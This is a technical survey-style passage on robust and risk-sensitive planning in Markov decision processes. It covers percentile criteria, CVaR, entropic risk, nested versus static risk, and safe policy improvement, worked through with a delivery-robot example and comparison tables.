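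$$\max_{\pi,\,y}\; y\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr\bigl(V^{\pi}_{\tilde P}(s_0)\ge y\mid\text{data}\bigr)\ge 1-\delta$$

Optimising a percentile gives a policy and a number $y$ such that the policy's expected return is at least $y$ in all but a fraction δ of the plausible models. Financial analysts call such a percentile value at risk, but they usually apply it to random gains and losses. Here it applies to the expected return under each model, so it reflects only differences between models.

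A uniform Dirichlet prior amounts to adding one imaginary run with each outcome to the robot's record for each route. The short route's posterior then has weights of 18 for punctuality, 3 for lateness and 2 for damage, and the long route's has weights of 351, 146 and 6.

| Value of one run | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal model | 9.10 | 8.74 |
| Average over the posterior | 8.61 | 8.72 |
| 5th percentile over the posterior | 7.48 | 8.57 |
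| Worst case, Clopper–Pearson intervals | 6.2 | 8.4 |
| Worst case, Hoeffding intervals | 5.40 | 8.00 |

The percentile planner chooses the long route, as the robust planner does, but guarantees a higher value for either route. This is partly because the interval sets protect both routes at once. If the operators split the 5% error probability between the routes and used the 2.5th percentile, the short route's figure would be about 7.2, still well above 6.2. The remaining gap is mostly because the intervals bound each probability separately, while the percentile bounds only the combination that determines the value.

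The percentile and interval figures also come with different guarantees. Among many robots whose true probabilities are drawn from the uniform prior, and whose 20 runs on the short route produced exactly 17, 2 and 1 of the three outcomes, 95% would have an expected value of at least 7.48 on that route. The interval figures need no prior and hold for both routes together in at least 95% of repeated data sets.

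If the prior is right, the bound for the policy with the best percentile still holds with probability $1-\delta$ after that policy is selected, because the selection depends only on the data and the posterior already takes the data into account.

### Why the exact problem is hard

Optimising a percentile requires choosing the models in which the policy may fall short of its guaranteed return. With 1,000 equally likely models and δ = 0.05, it may fall short in any 50, and there are about $10^{85}$ ways to choose them. The best choice of models and the best policy depend on each other.

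Even without this choice, the problem is hard because one policy has to do well in several whole models. Li (2025), in *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, shows that finding the policy with the best worst case is NP-hard even for a set of two transition functions, if the horizon is finite and the policy may use neither memory nor randomness. If a posterior gives each of two models half the probability and δ is below one half, the policy must do well in both, so the percentile problem is the same as Li's. The problem remains difficult when the policy may randomise, because Li constructs cases in which a search by small improvements can get stuck at an inferior policy. Rectangular sets avoid this difficulty by letting nature mix rows from different models.

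Delage and Mannor found an exception when the transition probabilities are known and the rewards are uncertain with a joint normal distribution. Let $x(s,a)$ be the expected discounted number of times that a policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. The policy's return is the sum of the rewards weighted by $x$, so it is also normally distributed, and the planner maximises

$$\mu^{\top}x-z\sqrt{x^{\top}\Sigma x}$$

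where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the rewards, and $z$ is 1.645 for δ = 0.05. This is a convex problem with efficient solvers. For other reward distributions, the problem is again NP-hard in general.

For uncertain transitions with a Dirichlet prior, one approach is to maximise an approximation to the posterior average return that corrects for the nonlinear effect of errors in the probabilities. As data accumulate, the plausible models agree more closely, and the policy with the best average comes close to achieving the best percentile. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey of the field, reports that its percentile falls short of the best by at most of the order of $1/\sqrt{\delta N}$, where $N$ is the number of trials of the least-tried state-action pair. With the short route's 20 runs, $\delta N$ is 1, and reducing the bound tenfold would take 2,000 runs. The approximate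 objective can also have several local optima, although general-purpose search has found useful policies in practice.

### Sets that protect one value function

Petrik and Russel (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, keep the robust backup but drop the requirement that the set contain the true model. They start from a simpler Bayesian method, the credible set. For each state-action pair, the planner samples transition probabilities from the posterior and finds the smallest L1 ball around their average that contains a fraction $1-\delta/(|S||A|)$ of the samples. By the union bound, the product of these balls contains the true model with posterior probability at least $1-\delta$. This method uses prior knowledge but still protects against errors in every direction, including those that do not affect the return.

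Their own method uses the value function to decide which errors matter:

1. Start a list with one value function $v$, such as the optimal one for the average model.
2. For each state-action pair and each $v$ on the list, compute the expected next value $p^{\top}v$ for every sampled distribution $p$. Find the threshold $g$ that a fraction $1-\delta/(|S||A|)$ of the samples reach.
3. Find the smallest L1 ball that touches the region $p^{\top}v\le g$ for every $v$ on the list. A linear program chooses both its centre and its radius.
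4. Solve the robust problem with these balls. If they also touch the corresponding regions for the new value function, stop. Otherwise, add that function to the list and return to step 2.

The ball only needs to touch the region, because nature can then push the expected next value down to $g$ or below, and the true expected value is at least $g$ with the required probability. If the list has only one value function, the ball can shrink to a single point, like the one-member set for the short route. The loop is necessary because the sets and the value function depend on each other.

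If the loop stops, the computed value is at most the policy's true return with posterior probability at least $1-\delta$. By the union bound, every robust backup is at or below the true one with at least this probability, and the robust value is then also at or below the true value. This argument relies on the Bayesian view, in which the data and the value function computed from them are fixed. Under the repeated-data guarantee, the value function varies with the same sampling errors as the counts, so protecting only the computed function is not enough.

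Petrik and Russel do not prove that the loop always stops. The planner can set a limit on the number of rounds and then use the credible set for any state-action pair that still fails the test.

Their simplest experiment had one action and five possible successors, with values from 1 to 5. They drew the true probabilities from a uniform prior, simulated 200 data sets of each size and computed 95% bounds. The new method's bound was too high about 5% of the time, as intended. The bounds from credible sets and Hoeffding sets were never too high, so these methods were more cautious than the confidence level required.

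The new method was also too cautious on two complete decision problems: RiverSwim, a standard test in which an agent must keep swimming against a current to reach a large reward, and a model of pest control. All the robust methods had a violation rate of 0% on both. In an earlier version of the pest-control test, Russel and Petrik (2018), in *Tight Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs*, found that the new bounds were tighter than those from credible sets by almost a factor of two. They attribute the remaining caution to the union bound over states, the approximate construction of the sets and rectangularity. The method gains tightness by protecting fewer directions, but it still has to combine its local guarantees in the same conservative way as an interval planner.

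### Intervals shaped by the value function

Interval planners can use the same idea by giving successors intervals of different widths. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (Behzadian, Russel and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example in which an action leads to one of two states worth 0.25 or to a third worth −1. The posterior is Dirichlet with weights of 10, 10 and 1, and δ is 0.2. Shifting probability between the first two states doesn't change the expected return, but a symmetric set still has to allow for errors of that kind. Such a set guarantees a return of only −0.06, while one that limits errors in the third state's probability more strictly guarantees 0.16. This is essentially the best possible guarantee, as the exact 20th percentile is 0.153 and the slight excess comes from using a finite sample.

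Russel, Behzadian and Petrik (2019), in *Optimizing Norm-Bounded Weighted Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs*, derive a rule for the widths. In an interval set, each successor's half-width is inversely proportional to the cube root of the distance between the successor's value and the median value, so a successor eight times as far from the median gets an interval half as wide. The planner then scales all the widths together until the set contains the required share of the posterior. For an L1 ball, the planner instead weights each error in proportion to the distance of the successor's value from the midpoint between the best and worst values. The 2021 article appears to have the two rules swapped.

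With 100 samples per state-action pair in RiverSwim, credible intervals of equal width guaranteed a return of 2,210 at 95% confidence, while shaped intervals guaranteed 17,943. Shaping L1 balls raised the guarantee from 2,278 to 21,591. The gain was smaller in an inventory problem, where shaping the intervals raised the guarantee from 158 to 251. Across five problems in the 2021 article, shaping the sets reduced the gap between the guaranteed and nominal returns by an average factor of 2.8.

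Shaping also helps planners who want a guarantee over repeated data sets. In RiverSwim, it raised the guarantee given by Hoeffding intervals from 490 to 7,156, and across the five problems it reduced the gap by an average factor of 1.6. However, Behzadian and colleagues point out that their theorem for this case requires weights chosen independently of the data. A planner can use part of the data to choose the widths and the rest to compute the bounds, but that leaves fewer trials for each step.

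### A backup that takes percentiles directly

Lobo, Zick and colleagues (2024), in *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, dispense with an explicit set altogether. Their planner computes the expected next value under each sampled distribution and takes a low percentile of the results:

$$V(s)\;\leftarrow\;\max_a\;\operatorname{VaR}_{\delta/|S|}\Bigl[\sum_{s'}\tilde P(s'\mid s,a)\bigl(r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\bigr)\Bigr]$$

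$\operatorname{VaR}_\alpha$ is the value that a fraction $1-\alpha$ of the samples reach or exceed. The backup converges for the same reason as the ordinary one, and its result is a lower bound on the percentile criterion. The planner divides δ by the number of states instead of the number of state-action pairs, because the bound for a given policy involves only the actions it takes.

This backup helps most when actions have many possible successors. With enough data, the posterior is nearly normal, and a credible region must then extend much further in some directions than a percentile for one value function requires. At the 5% level, it must extend at least 2.5 times as far for ten successors and 6.7 times as far for a hundred, and this ratio grows roughly with the square root of the number of successors.

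Lobo and colleagues compared the methods on small problems with δ = 0.05. Each figure in the table is the 5th percentile of a policy's expected return over a separate sample of models from the posterior, and higher is better. The two pest-control problems differ in the number of posterior samples.

| Problem | Percentile backup | Credible intervals | Credible L1 ball | Shaped L1 ball | Soft-robust | Hoeffding |
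|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim | 68.5 | 67.3 | 67.3 | 67.9 | 61.8 | 51.5 |
| Inventory | 458 | 199 | 370 | 454 | 461 | 0 |
| Pest control, small | −3,102 | −7,909 | −5,615 | −5,290 | −3,647 | −8,648 |
| Pest control | −4,577 | −9,034 | −6,013 | −5,408 | −6,933 | −9,127 |

The percentile backup did best on both pest-control problems and close to best on inventory. On RiverSwim, its lead was well within the margin of error. These results are strong evidence that unshaped sets can lead to much worse policies, not just lower reported bounds for the same policies. But the test models came from the same posterior that the Bayesian planners used, so the experiment could not show how much a wrong prior would hurt their performance.

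### Averages, nested sets and learning during execution

A milder criterion, often called soft-robust, maximises the average return over the plausible models. Some versions give extra weight to the worst models. The average can be high even when returns are poor in a few models, so it offers no guarantee at a given confidence level. In the comparison above, the soft-robust planner had the best result on inventory but did much worse than the percentile backup on the larger pest-control problem.

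The survey describes a family of criteria from Chen and Bowling (2012) that lie between the average and the worst case. The planner draws $N$ models from the posterior and scores a policy by its average return over the $k$ models in which it does worst. With $k = 10$ and $N = 200$, this score approximates the average over the worst 5% of models, which is about 7.1 for the robot's short route. Unlike a percentile, this average takes into account how bad the models below the percentile are. It is also easier to optimise, because its weights never increase as the models get better, while a percentile puts all its weight on one point. However, with uncertain transitions, the running time of Chen and Bowling's method still grows exponentially with the number of steps, because the best policy may depend on the whole history.

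The method in *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Xu and Mannor, 2010) requires less than a full prior. The planner specifies several nested sets and a probability that each contains the true model, taken from its confidence level. It then maximises the expected return under the worst distribution over models that is consistent with those probabilities. Suppose the robot's operators use a 50% Hoeffding set, the 95% set and the set of all distributions. The short route's worst-case values in these sets are 6.28, 5.40 and 0. The worst distribution puts weights of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05 on these values, for a total of 5.57, while the long route gets 7.69. This calculation gives weight to the models the data support best and also counts the 5% of cases that a single 95% set ignores. Xu and Mannor show that such problems reduce to ordinary robust planning with one combined set.

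All these planners choose a policy from the data they already have. Bayes-adaptive planning also takes into account what the agent will learn while acting. It adds the table of counts $n$ to the state and solves

$$V(s,n)=\max_a\sum_{s'}\bar P_n(s'\mid s,a)\,\bigl[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s',n')\bigr]$$

where $\bar P_n$ is the posterior average of the transition probabilities and $n'$ is the table after adding the new observation. An action can then be worth taking for the information it provides.

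Under the uniform prior, the robot's short route is worth 0.11 less than the long one on average, but there is about a 48% chance that the short route is better. If the operators can repair the robot and have thousands of deliveries ahead, a few more trials of the short route would do little harm and could improve deliveries for years. A robust planner that always takes the long route never collects that data, so the short route's intervals never narrow.

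The drawback is the size of the enlarged problem. After 100 deliveries, the six outcome counts alone can take about 97 million combinations of values, so planners have to approximate. A risk-averse version applies a measure such as CVaR to the return of the enlarged process. It penalises both model uncertainty and chance, but the agent can still reduce model uncertainty by learning.

### What planners give up with a percentile

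The percentile guarantee is only as reliable as the prior. Reducing the robot's prior from one imaginary run per outcome to half a run changes the short route's average to 8.84 and the long route's to 8.73, which reverses the choice between them. The 5th percentile is less sensitive to that change, but it can also mislead. Suppose the operators base the short route's prior on 100 runs of a supposedly similar robot, of which 95 were punctual, 4 were late and 1 ended in damage. The route's 5th percentile rises to about 9.4, so the percentile planner takes it.

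If the two robots are not alike, and the true probabilities of lateness and damage are both 0.1, the short route's expected value is 8.6. With that prior, the supposed 95% bound would exceed the true value in more than 99% of data sets of 20 runs. Interval sets do not have this weakness. Defenders of the Bayesian method can reply that good prior knowledge makes small data sets usable, and that enough data eventually outweigh any prior that does not rule out the truth. The first reply is persuasive for the pest-control models, where ecologists know the form of the growth equation, but less so when the prior is chosen only for mathematical convenience.

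A bound for one value function also doesn't carry over to another. If the robot's customers came to value a late delivery at 2 instead of 6, the operators could keep their confidence intervals and run the backup again. The one-member set at the start, however, would give 7.16 for the short route, although the 5th percentile would have fallen below 6.8. A planner who has kept the posterior can recompute the percentile, but someone who received only the shaped set cannot tell that its guarantee no longer holds.

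The approximate methods also need very low percentiles in large problems. With 1,000 states and δ = 0.05, the percentile backup uses the 0.00005 quantile in each state. On average, only one posterior sample in 20,000 would fall below that quantile, so the 1,000 samples per state-action pair that Petrik and Russel drew in their small problems would be far too few. The planner would need many more samples or an assumed shape for the tail of the posterior, while an interval planner computes its bounds directly from the counts.

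## The case for measuring risk on the return

Worst-case and percentile planners weight the possible models differently, but both score a policy within each model by its expected return. If the robot's operators knew that all six probabilities matched the observed frequencies, both kinds of planner would choose the short route, even though it damages the robot five times as often as the long one.

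Advocates of risk measures object that a plan can be too dangerous even if the planner knows the model perfectly. Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, gives the example of an aggressive treatment that works best for most patients but harms a minority. With more data, the planner could better estimate the size of that minority, but the treatment would still harm them. Good and bad outcomes average out over the catalogue firm's many customers, but not for a patient who takes the treatment once.

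### Scoring a random return

A risk measure turns the distribution of a return into a single number, which the planner maximises instead of the expected value. CVaR is the average of the worst fraction λ of outcomes. It equals the mean at λ = 1 and approaches the worst possible outcome as λ approaches 0.

Suppose the robot's operators choose λ = 0.1. On the short route, half of the worst tenth of runs end in damage, worth 0, and half arrive late, worth 6, so the CVaR is 3.0. On the long route, only a tenth of the worst tenth of runs end in damage, and the CVaR is 5.4. The CVaR planner therefore takes the long route, and keeps taking it no matter how many further runs confirm the same frequencies. The interval planner eventually switches to the short route. The long route has the higher CVaR at any level between 0.01 and 0.21.

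The entropic risk measure takes every outcome into account but gives bad ones more weight:

$$\mathrm{ERM}_\theta(X)=-\frac1\theta\,\ln\mathbb E\bigl[e^{-\theta X}\bigr]$$

A larger θ means more aversion to risk, and the measure approaches the mean as θ approaches 0. At θ = 0.1, the short route scores 8.73 and the long one 8.52. At θ = 0.2, the scores are 8.17 and 8.25, so the planner switches to the long route.

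A risk measure is called coherent if it meets four conditions. A return that is never worse than another must score at least as high. Adding a fixed amount to every outcome must add that amount to the score. A weighted average of two returns must score at least as high as the same weighted average of their scores, so diversification is never penalized. Multiplying every outcome by a positive number must multiply the score by that number. CVaR meets all four conditions, and banking regulators have adopted it. The entropic measure fails the last one. If the operators doubled all the robot's rewards and kept θ at 0.1, the preferred route would change from the short one to the long one, even though only the unit of reward had changed.

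A defender of expected values can reply that the operators set the rewards wrongly, which is a good answer when the harm belongs to a single event. If damage were worth less than −9 instead of 0, even an ordinary planner with the nominal model would take the long route. The reply works less well when the harm depends on the total damage, because a fixed reward for each event cannot express that a firm can absorb one damaged robot a year but not five.

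### Every coherent measure is a worst case

Risk measures and robust planning turn out to be closely related. On a finite set of outcomes, every coherent risk measure $\rho$ is the lowest expected value over some convex set $\mathcal Q$ of distributions:

$$\rho(X)=\min_{q\in\mathcal Q}\ \mathbb E_q[X]$$

This is the dual representation. The earlier formula for CVaR is the case where $\mathcal Q$ limits each outcome's probability to $1/\lambda$ times its original value. At λ = 0.1, the probability of damage on the short route can rise from 0.05 to 0.50. The least favourable distribution puts the other 0.50 on lateness, which gives 3.0 again. On the long route, the probability of damage can rise to 0.10 and the other 0.90 goes to lateness, which gives 5.4.

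The entropic measure is not coherent, but it has a similar representation in which nature pays for its changes and faces no fixed limit:

$$\mathrm{ERM}_\theta(X)=\min_{q}\Bigl\{\mathbb E_q[X]+\tfrac1\theta\,D(q\,\|\,p)\Bigr\}$$

Here $p$ is the original distribution and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence used earlier for likelihood sets. At θ = 0.2, the minimising distribution for the short route raises the probability of damage from 0.05 to 0.26. With a larger change, the penalty would rise by more than the expected value fell.

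The operators may still be certain that damage has probability 0.05. The pessimistic distribution describes how much they dislike bad outcomes, not what they think the probabilities might be.

### Risk measured at every step

A planner with many steps ahead must decide where to apply the measure. The nested approach applies it at each transition, so that the value of a state already includes the risk of everything after it:

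$$V(s)=\max_a\ \mathrm{CVaR}_\lambda\bigl[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\bigr],\qquad s'\sim\hat P(\cdot\mid s,a)$$

By the dual representation, this is a robust backup with the uncertainty set

$$\mathcal U_{s,a}=\Bigl\{p:\ 0\le p(s')\le \tfrac1\lambda\,\hat P(s'\mid s,a),\ \ \sum_{s'}p(s')=1\Bigr\}$$

which is an interval set. Every lower bound is 0, and every upper bound is the nominal probability divided by λ (or 1, if that is smaller). Osogami (2012), in *Robustness and risk-sensitivity in Markov decision processes*, proved for problems with a finite horizon that the two planners choose the same actions in every state. He also proved that maximising an expected exponential utility, which is the entropic criterion, is equivalent to a robust problem in which nature pays a divergence penalty at each step.

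The nested planner can therefore use the sorting procedure, and unmodified software for interval models can solve its problem. Discounted problems with no time limit work the same way. *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (2020) shows for a broad class of risk measures that the backup still converges and that some optimal policy depends only on the current state.

The nested score is harder to interpret. Suppose the operators can repair the robot, and it makes 100 independent deliveries with no discounting. The nested CVaR at level 0.1 is 100 times the score for one delivery, or 300 on the short route and 540 on the long one. But the expected total on the short route is 910, with a standard deviation of 24, so a total near 300 is practically impossible. The average of the worst tenth of totals is about 865 on the short route and 838 on the long one. A firm that cares about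 its total should take the short route, but the nested planner takes the long one every time. The nested score would make sense if a different customer bore the outcome of each delivery, since it adds up each customer's expected outcome in the worst tenth of cases.

The timing of information also affects the nested score. If a single draw gives the agent a prize of 1 with probability 0.75 and nothing otherwise, the CVaR at level 0.5 is 0.5. If two fair coins decide the prize instead, and the agent loses only when both land tails, the odds are the same but the nested score is 0. After a first tail, the worst half of the remaining outcomes is a certain loss, so that position scores 0. The first coin lands tails with probability one half, so the worst half of outcomes at the start also scores 0.

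Grand-Clément reports that, under fairly general conditions, the entropic measure and its two limits, the mean and the worst possible outcome, are the only risk measures that planners can apply step by step and still get a score that depends only on the distribution of the total reward. Of these, only the two limits are coherent. Discounting also makes a planner who uses the entropic measure less averse to risk later in the plan, because multiplying a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$ has the same effect as replacing the risk-aversion parameter $\theta$ with $\theta\gamma^t$.

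### Risk measured on the whole return

The static approach applies the measure once, to the total. For an agent that cares about the total, this is much easier to explain, because CVaR at level 0.1 is the average over the worst tenth of complete runs. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, worked out what it means in terms of model error. Nature may multiply the probability of each transition by some factor, but the product of the factors along any complete trajectory must not exceed $1/\lambda$:

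$$\prod_{t}\frac{p(s_{t+1}\mid s_0,\dots,s_t)}{\hat P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}\ \le\ \frac1\lambda$$

At λ = 0.1, nature has a budget of 10 for the whole run. If it makes damage five times as likely on the first delivery, then in runs where that delivery ends in damage, it can at most double the probability of damage on the second. So the transition probabilities nature can choose in a state depend on how the agent got there. Because the set links different states and times, it is not rectangular, and the ordinary robust backup does not apply.

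Chow and colleagues describe the nested criterion as very conservative by comparison, because it lets the worst happen at every step. Nested CVaR is much too cautious about many small gambles that average out, as in the 100 deliveries, but it can be slightly less cautious than static CVaR about a single disaster that could happen at any time. Suppose each step of the earlier 20-step task fails with probability 0.01, and success is worth 1 and failure 0. At level 0.5, the nested planner doubles each failure probability and gets $0.98^{20}$, or 0.67. The static planner doubles the probability that the whole task fails, from 0.18 to 0.36, and gets 0.64. The static value is lower because nature makes early successes slightly less likely, which leaves it more of its budget later in those runs. By the last step it can multiply the failure probability by about 2.5.

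Static CVaR is also time-inconsistent, meaning that a planner who recalculates partway through may abandon a plan that was best at the start. Over 100 deliveries, always taking the short route has a higher static CVaR than always taking the long one. But if the operators recalculated before the last delivery, they would compare the scores for a single run, 3.0 for the short route and 5.4 for the long one, and switch to the long route even if nothing unexpected had happened.

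One way round both difficulties uses another formula for CVaR:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\lambda(Z)=\max_{b}\Bigl\{\,b-\frac1\lambda\,\mathbb E\bigl[\max(b-Z,\,0)\bigr]\Bigr\}$$

The number $b$ is a target, and the expectation is the average shortfall below it. For a single delivery, the best target is 6 on either route. The expected shortfall is then 0.30 on the short route and 0.06 on the long one, which gives CVaRs of 3.0 and 5.4. For a fixed target, minimising the expected shortfall is an ordinary planning problem if the state includes the reward collected so far. The planner solves this problem for different targets and keeps the best one. *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk criteria* (2011) showed that the problem reduces in this way to an ordinary process with a larger state space. An agent that keeps its original target has no reason to change its plan partway through.

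The amount of computation this method needs depends on the number of possible totals. The 100 deliveries can produce at most 501 different totals, since every reward is an even number. If rewards can take any value, the total is continuous and the planner has to approximate it.

Even with the best target, different actions can give the same CVaR. For example, if the robot has already earned more than its target before the last delivery, its choice of route can't affect the CVaR. Rigter found that several policies can share the best possible CVaR, and developed an algorithm that picks the one with the highest expected return.

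### Why a popular algorithm for static CVaR fails

Chow and colleagues proposed enlarging the state in a different way that seemed to require less computation. Their program tracks the current risk level instead of the total so far. The risk level is a number between 0 and 1 that changes as nature uses up its budget. For a fixed policy, the CVaR at one step is a weighted average of the CVaRs at the next step, each at its own risk level, and nature chooses the weights. Chow and colleagues turned this into a backup by letting the planner choose the best action separately for each state and risk level. They presented it as a way to find the optimal policy for all risk levels at once, and many later algorithms built on it.

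Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) showed in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that the backup can give the wrong answer no matter how finely the program divides the risk levels. In their counterexample, an agent starts in one of two states with equal probability. In the first state, the agent can accept a reward of 0 or take a gamble that gives 100 with probability 0.6 and −50 with probability 0.4. The second state gives a reward of 10. The risk level is 0.5, so nature may put any weight $\zeta$ from 0 to 1 on the first state.

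| Order of choice | Nature's weight on the first state | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Planner commits to accepting 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Planner commits to the gamble | 0.4 | −14 |
| Nature commits first, then the planner chooses | 0.6 | 4 |

The true optimum is 0, because the agent must choose its policy before knowing which runs will fall in the worst half. The program reports 4 because it lets the planner respond to nature's weight. At a weight of 0.6, it also gives accepting 0 and taking the gamble the same score, so it may well return the gamble, whose true CVaR is −14. The error always makes the policy look safer than it is, which is the more harmful kind in a method meant for dangerous situations.

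Interval sets avoid this problem because their rectangular structure makes the order of choice irrelevant, but static CVaR lacks that structure. Hau and colleagues confirm that the decomposition still correctly evaluates a policy whose actions do not depend on the risk level, and that the problem does not affect methods that track the accumulated reward. They also prove that a similar program finds the best policy for value at risk, which is a percentile of the return. In that case, choosing the policy and choosing the risk levels are both maximisations, so their order does not matter.

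Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, traced the failure to an earlier step, the evaluation of policies whose actions depend on the risk level. The program's value for such a policy is an upper bound on its true CVaR. The two are equal only if nature's weights satisfy a set of consistency constraints, and in the known failures no weights satisfy all of them. Godbout and Durand also constructed a problem in which no single policy of this kind is optimal from every starting risk level, so a better algorithm could not achieve the original aim. They advise choosing one risk level and training a policy for it.

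### A radius from data and a radius from taste

Nested CVaR and statistical confidence can produce similar intervals. Osogami noted that CVaR at a low level ignores good outcomes. On the short route, for example, the worst distribution gives punctuality a probability of 0. He therefore allowed weighted averages of CVaR at several levels. If the operators give equal weight to the mean and to CVaR at level 0.1, the short route scores 6.05 and the long one 7.07. This criterion also corresponds to an interval set, whose lower bounds are half the nominal probabilities. For damage on the short route, the interval is [0.025, 0.275], close to the Clopper–Pearson interval of [0.0002, 0.32].

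The resemblance disappears as data accumulate. After 2,000 runs with the same frequencies, the Clopper–Pearson interval would shrink to about [0.04, 0.06], but the risk-averse interval would still be [0.025, 0.275]. The risk-averse interval's width reflects a preference, which more data should not change. The data also cannot determine whether λ should be 0.1 or 0.3.

Using a CVaR set as if it were a confidence set can cause serious errors when data are scarce. CVaR multiplies nominal probabilities, so an outcome that has never occurred keeps a probability of zero. Suppose the short route's one damaged run had been late instead. Its nominal CVaR at level 0.1 would be 6.0, above the long route's 5.4, and a planner meant to be cautious would choose the short route after only 20 runs, even though a route that damages the robot one time in ten has a 12% chance of producing no damage in that many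 runs. If the damaged run had stayed as it was and one of the two late runs had also ended in damage, the CVaR would be 0. A single run can move the estimate by 3 points in either direction because the worst tenth of 20 runs is only two runs.

CVaR is also more sensitive than the mean to errors in the model, so a planner who worries about the worst outcomes has more reason to worry about the model. On either route, moving a probability of 0.01 from punctuality to damage lowers the expected value by 0.1 but the CVaR at level 0.1 by 0.6. In general, if two models' probabilities for any event differ by at most $\varepsilon$, and returns span a range $R$, their expected returns differ by at most $\varepsilon R$ and their CVaRs at level $\lambda$ by at most $\varepsilon R/\lambda$.

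### Covering both kinds of risk

A planner can combine the two by measuring risk within each candidate model and then taking the worst model in the interval set:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{P\in\mathcal U}\ \mathrm{CVaR}_\lambda\bigl(\text{return of }\pi\text{ under }P\bigr)$$

The operators' attitude to chance determines the level λ, while the data and the confidence level determine the size of $\mathcal U$. The guarantee for expected returns also holds for CVaR, so with probability at least $1-\delta$, the chosen policy's true CVaR is no lower than the computed value. Unlike the Bayes-adaptive version of risk-averse planning, this approach needs no prior distribution.

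The calculation for a single step is barely harder than before. For every k, the sorting procedure gives the k worst outcomes the largest total probability that the intervals allow. The resulting distribution is therefore the worst one for CVaR at every level, and the planner only has to average its worst fraction λ. The table uses λ = 0.1 and Clopper–Pearson intervals, and its last two columns assume that the frequencies never change.

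| Criterion | Short, now | Long, now | Short, unlimited data | Long, unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal expected value | 9.10 | 8.74 | 9.10 | 8.74 |
| Worst-case expected value | 6.2 | 8.4 | 9.10 | 8.74 |
| Nominal CVaR | 3.0 | 5.4 | 3.0 | 5.4 |
| Worst-case CVaR | 0 | 4.3 | 3.0 | 5.4 |

The worst-case CVaR improves as the operators learn more, but randomness in the outcomes limits how far it can improve. The looser Hoeffding intervals would reduce the long route's current worst-case CVaR from 4.3 to 1.0, so tight intervals matter much more for CVaR than they did for expected values.

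Over many steps, the nested version of this criterion is another rectangular robust problem, and repeating the backup solves it. It is hard to interpret for the same reasons as the nested score, and its statistical caution also compounds from step to step. For the static version, the planner can fix a target, add the accumulated reward to the state, and use the robust backup to minimise the worst-case expected shortfall below that target. The best result over all targets is a lower bound on the worst-case CVaR. It may be too low because the worst-case transition probabilities can vary with the accumulated reward in the enlarged problem.

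Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, combine static CVaR with rectangular confidence sets for a different purpose. Their agent learns its rewards from people who compare each of its runs with a fixed reference run, while an adversary may reverse a limited number of the answers. The agent also has to estimate the transition probabilities. In each episode it plans with the most *favourable* model and rewards that its confidence sets allow, so that it tries actions it knows little about. Ni and Lai bound its regret, the total CVaR it loses over all episodes compared with the best policy. With $S$ states, $A$ actions, $H$ steps per episode and $K$ episodes, the part due to unknown transitions is, up to logarithmic factors, of the order of

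$$\frac{H}{\lambda}\bigl(SA+S\sqrt{AK}\bigr)$$

The factor $1/\lambda$ appears again, so at $\lambda = 0.1$ this part of the bound is ten times as large as for expected returns. The penalty for reversed answers grows by the same factor, because all the errors may fall on the few runs that determine the CVaR.

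## Does worst-case planning cost more return than it protects?

Operators can use risk measures and worst-case bounds to judge how badly a policy might do. Those who already have a working policy usually also want to know whether a new one will do better. This is hardest to judge in offline reinforcement learning, where they must choose a policy using a fixed set of records and can't run further trials. Critics argue that worst-case planning often gives up more return in this setting than it protects, and can even leave operators worse off than under their existing policy.

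### How a robust policy can be worse than the old one

Suppose the robot's operators have been using the short route, and the true probabilities match the recorded runs. The robust planner moves them to the long route. Its guarantee holds, but the operators now earn 0.36 less per delivery than before. The long route had the higher lower bound only because the short route's bound underestimated its true return by 3.70, compared with 0.74 for the long route.

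The loss can be much larger in longer problems. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, compared several planners on a 25-square grid. The agent starts in one corner and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the opposite one, with γ = 0.95. It moves in the direction it chooses 75% of the time. The existing policy was worth 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. For each setting, they used the existing policy to generate 100,000 data sets, ran every planner on each one and calculated the true value of the resulting policies. The nominal planner beat the existing policy on average. The robust planner did worse than the nominal one because its policies kept the agent in the middle of the grid, where the data were densest, instead of sending it to the goal.

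Two details weaken this as evidence against worst-case planning in general. The planner used L1 sets, and the usual formula for their radius treats all 25 squares as possible successors of every move. After 100 trials of a move, the set still allowed 35% of the probability to shift to any square on the grid. A planner who knew that each move has at most four possible outcomes could cut this to 22%. The robust method also includes a safety check, under which the planner keeps the old policy unless the new one's lower bound is high enough. Every new policy failed this check, so a planner who obeyed it would never have left the old policy, but Laroche and his co-authors reported the rejected policies anyway.

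### Comparing both policies in the same model

A new policy passes the usual safety check only if its worst-case value exceeds the *best*-case value of the old one. This is so strict that if the operators were already using the long route, that route would fail as a replacement for itself, because its worst-case value is 8.00 and its best-case value is 9.10. These values come from different models, at most one of which can be true.

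Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, instead compare the two policies within each model and then take the worst comparison:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P\in\mathcal U}\ \bigl[V^{\pi}_{P}(s_0)-V^{\pi_B}_{P}(s_0)\bigr]$$

Here $\pi_B$ is the old policy. It scores zero against itself, so the best score is never negative. So if the set contains the true transition function, the chosen policy is at least as good as the old one. Researchers call this goal safe policy improvement.

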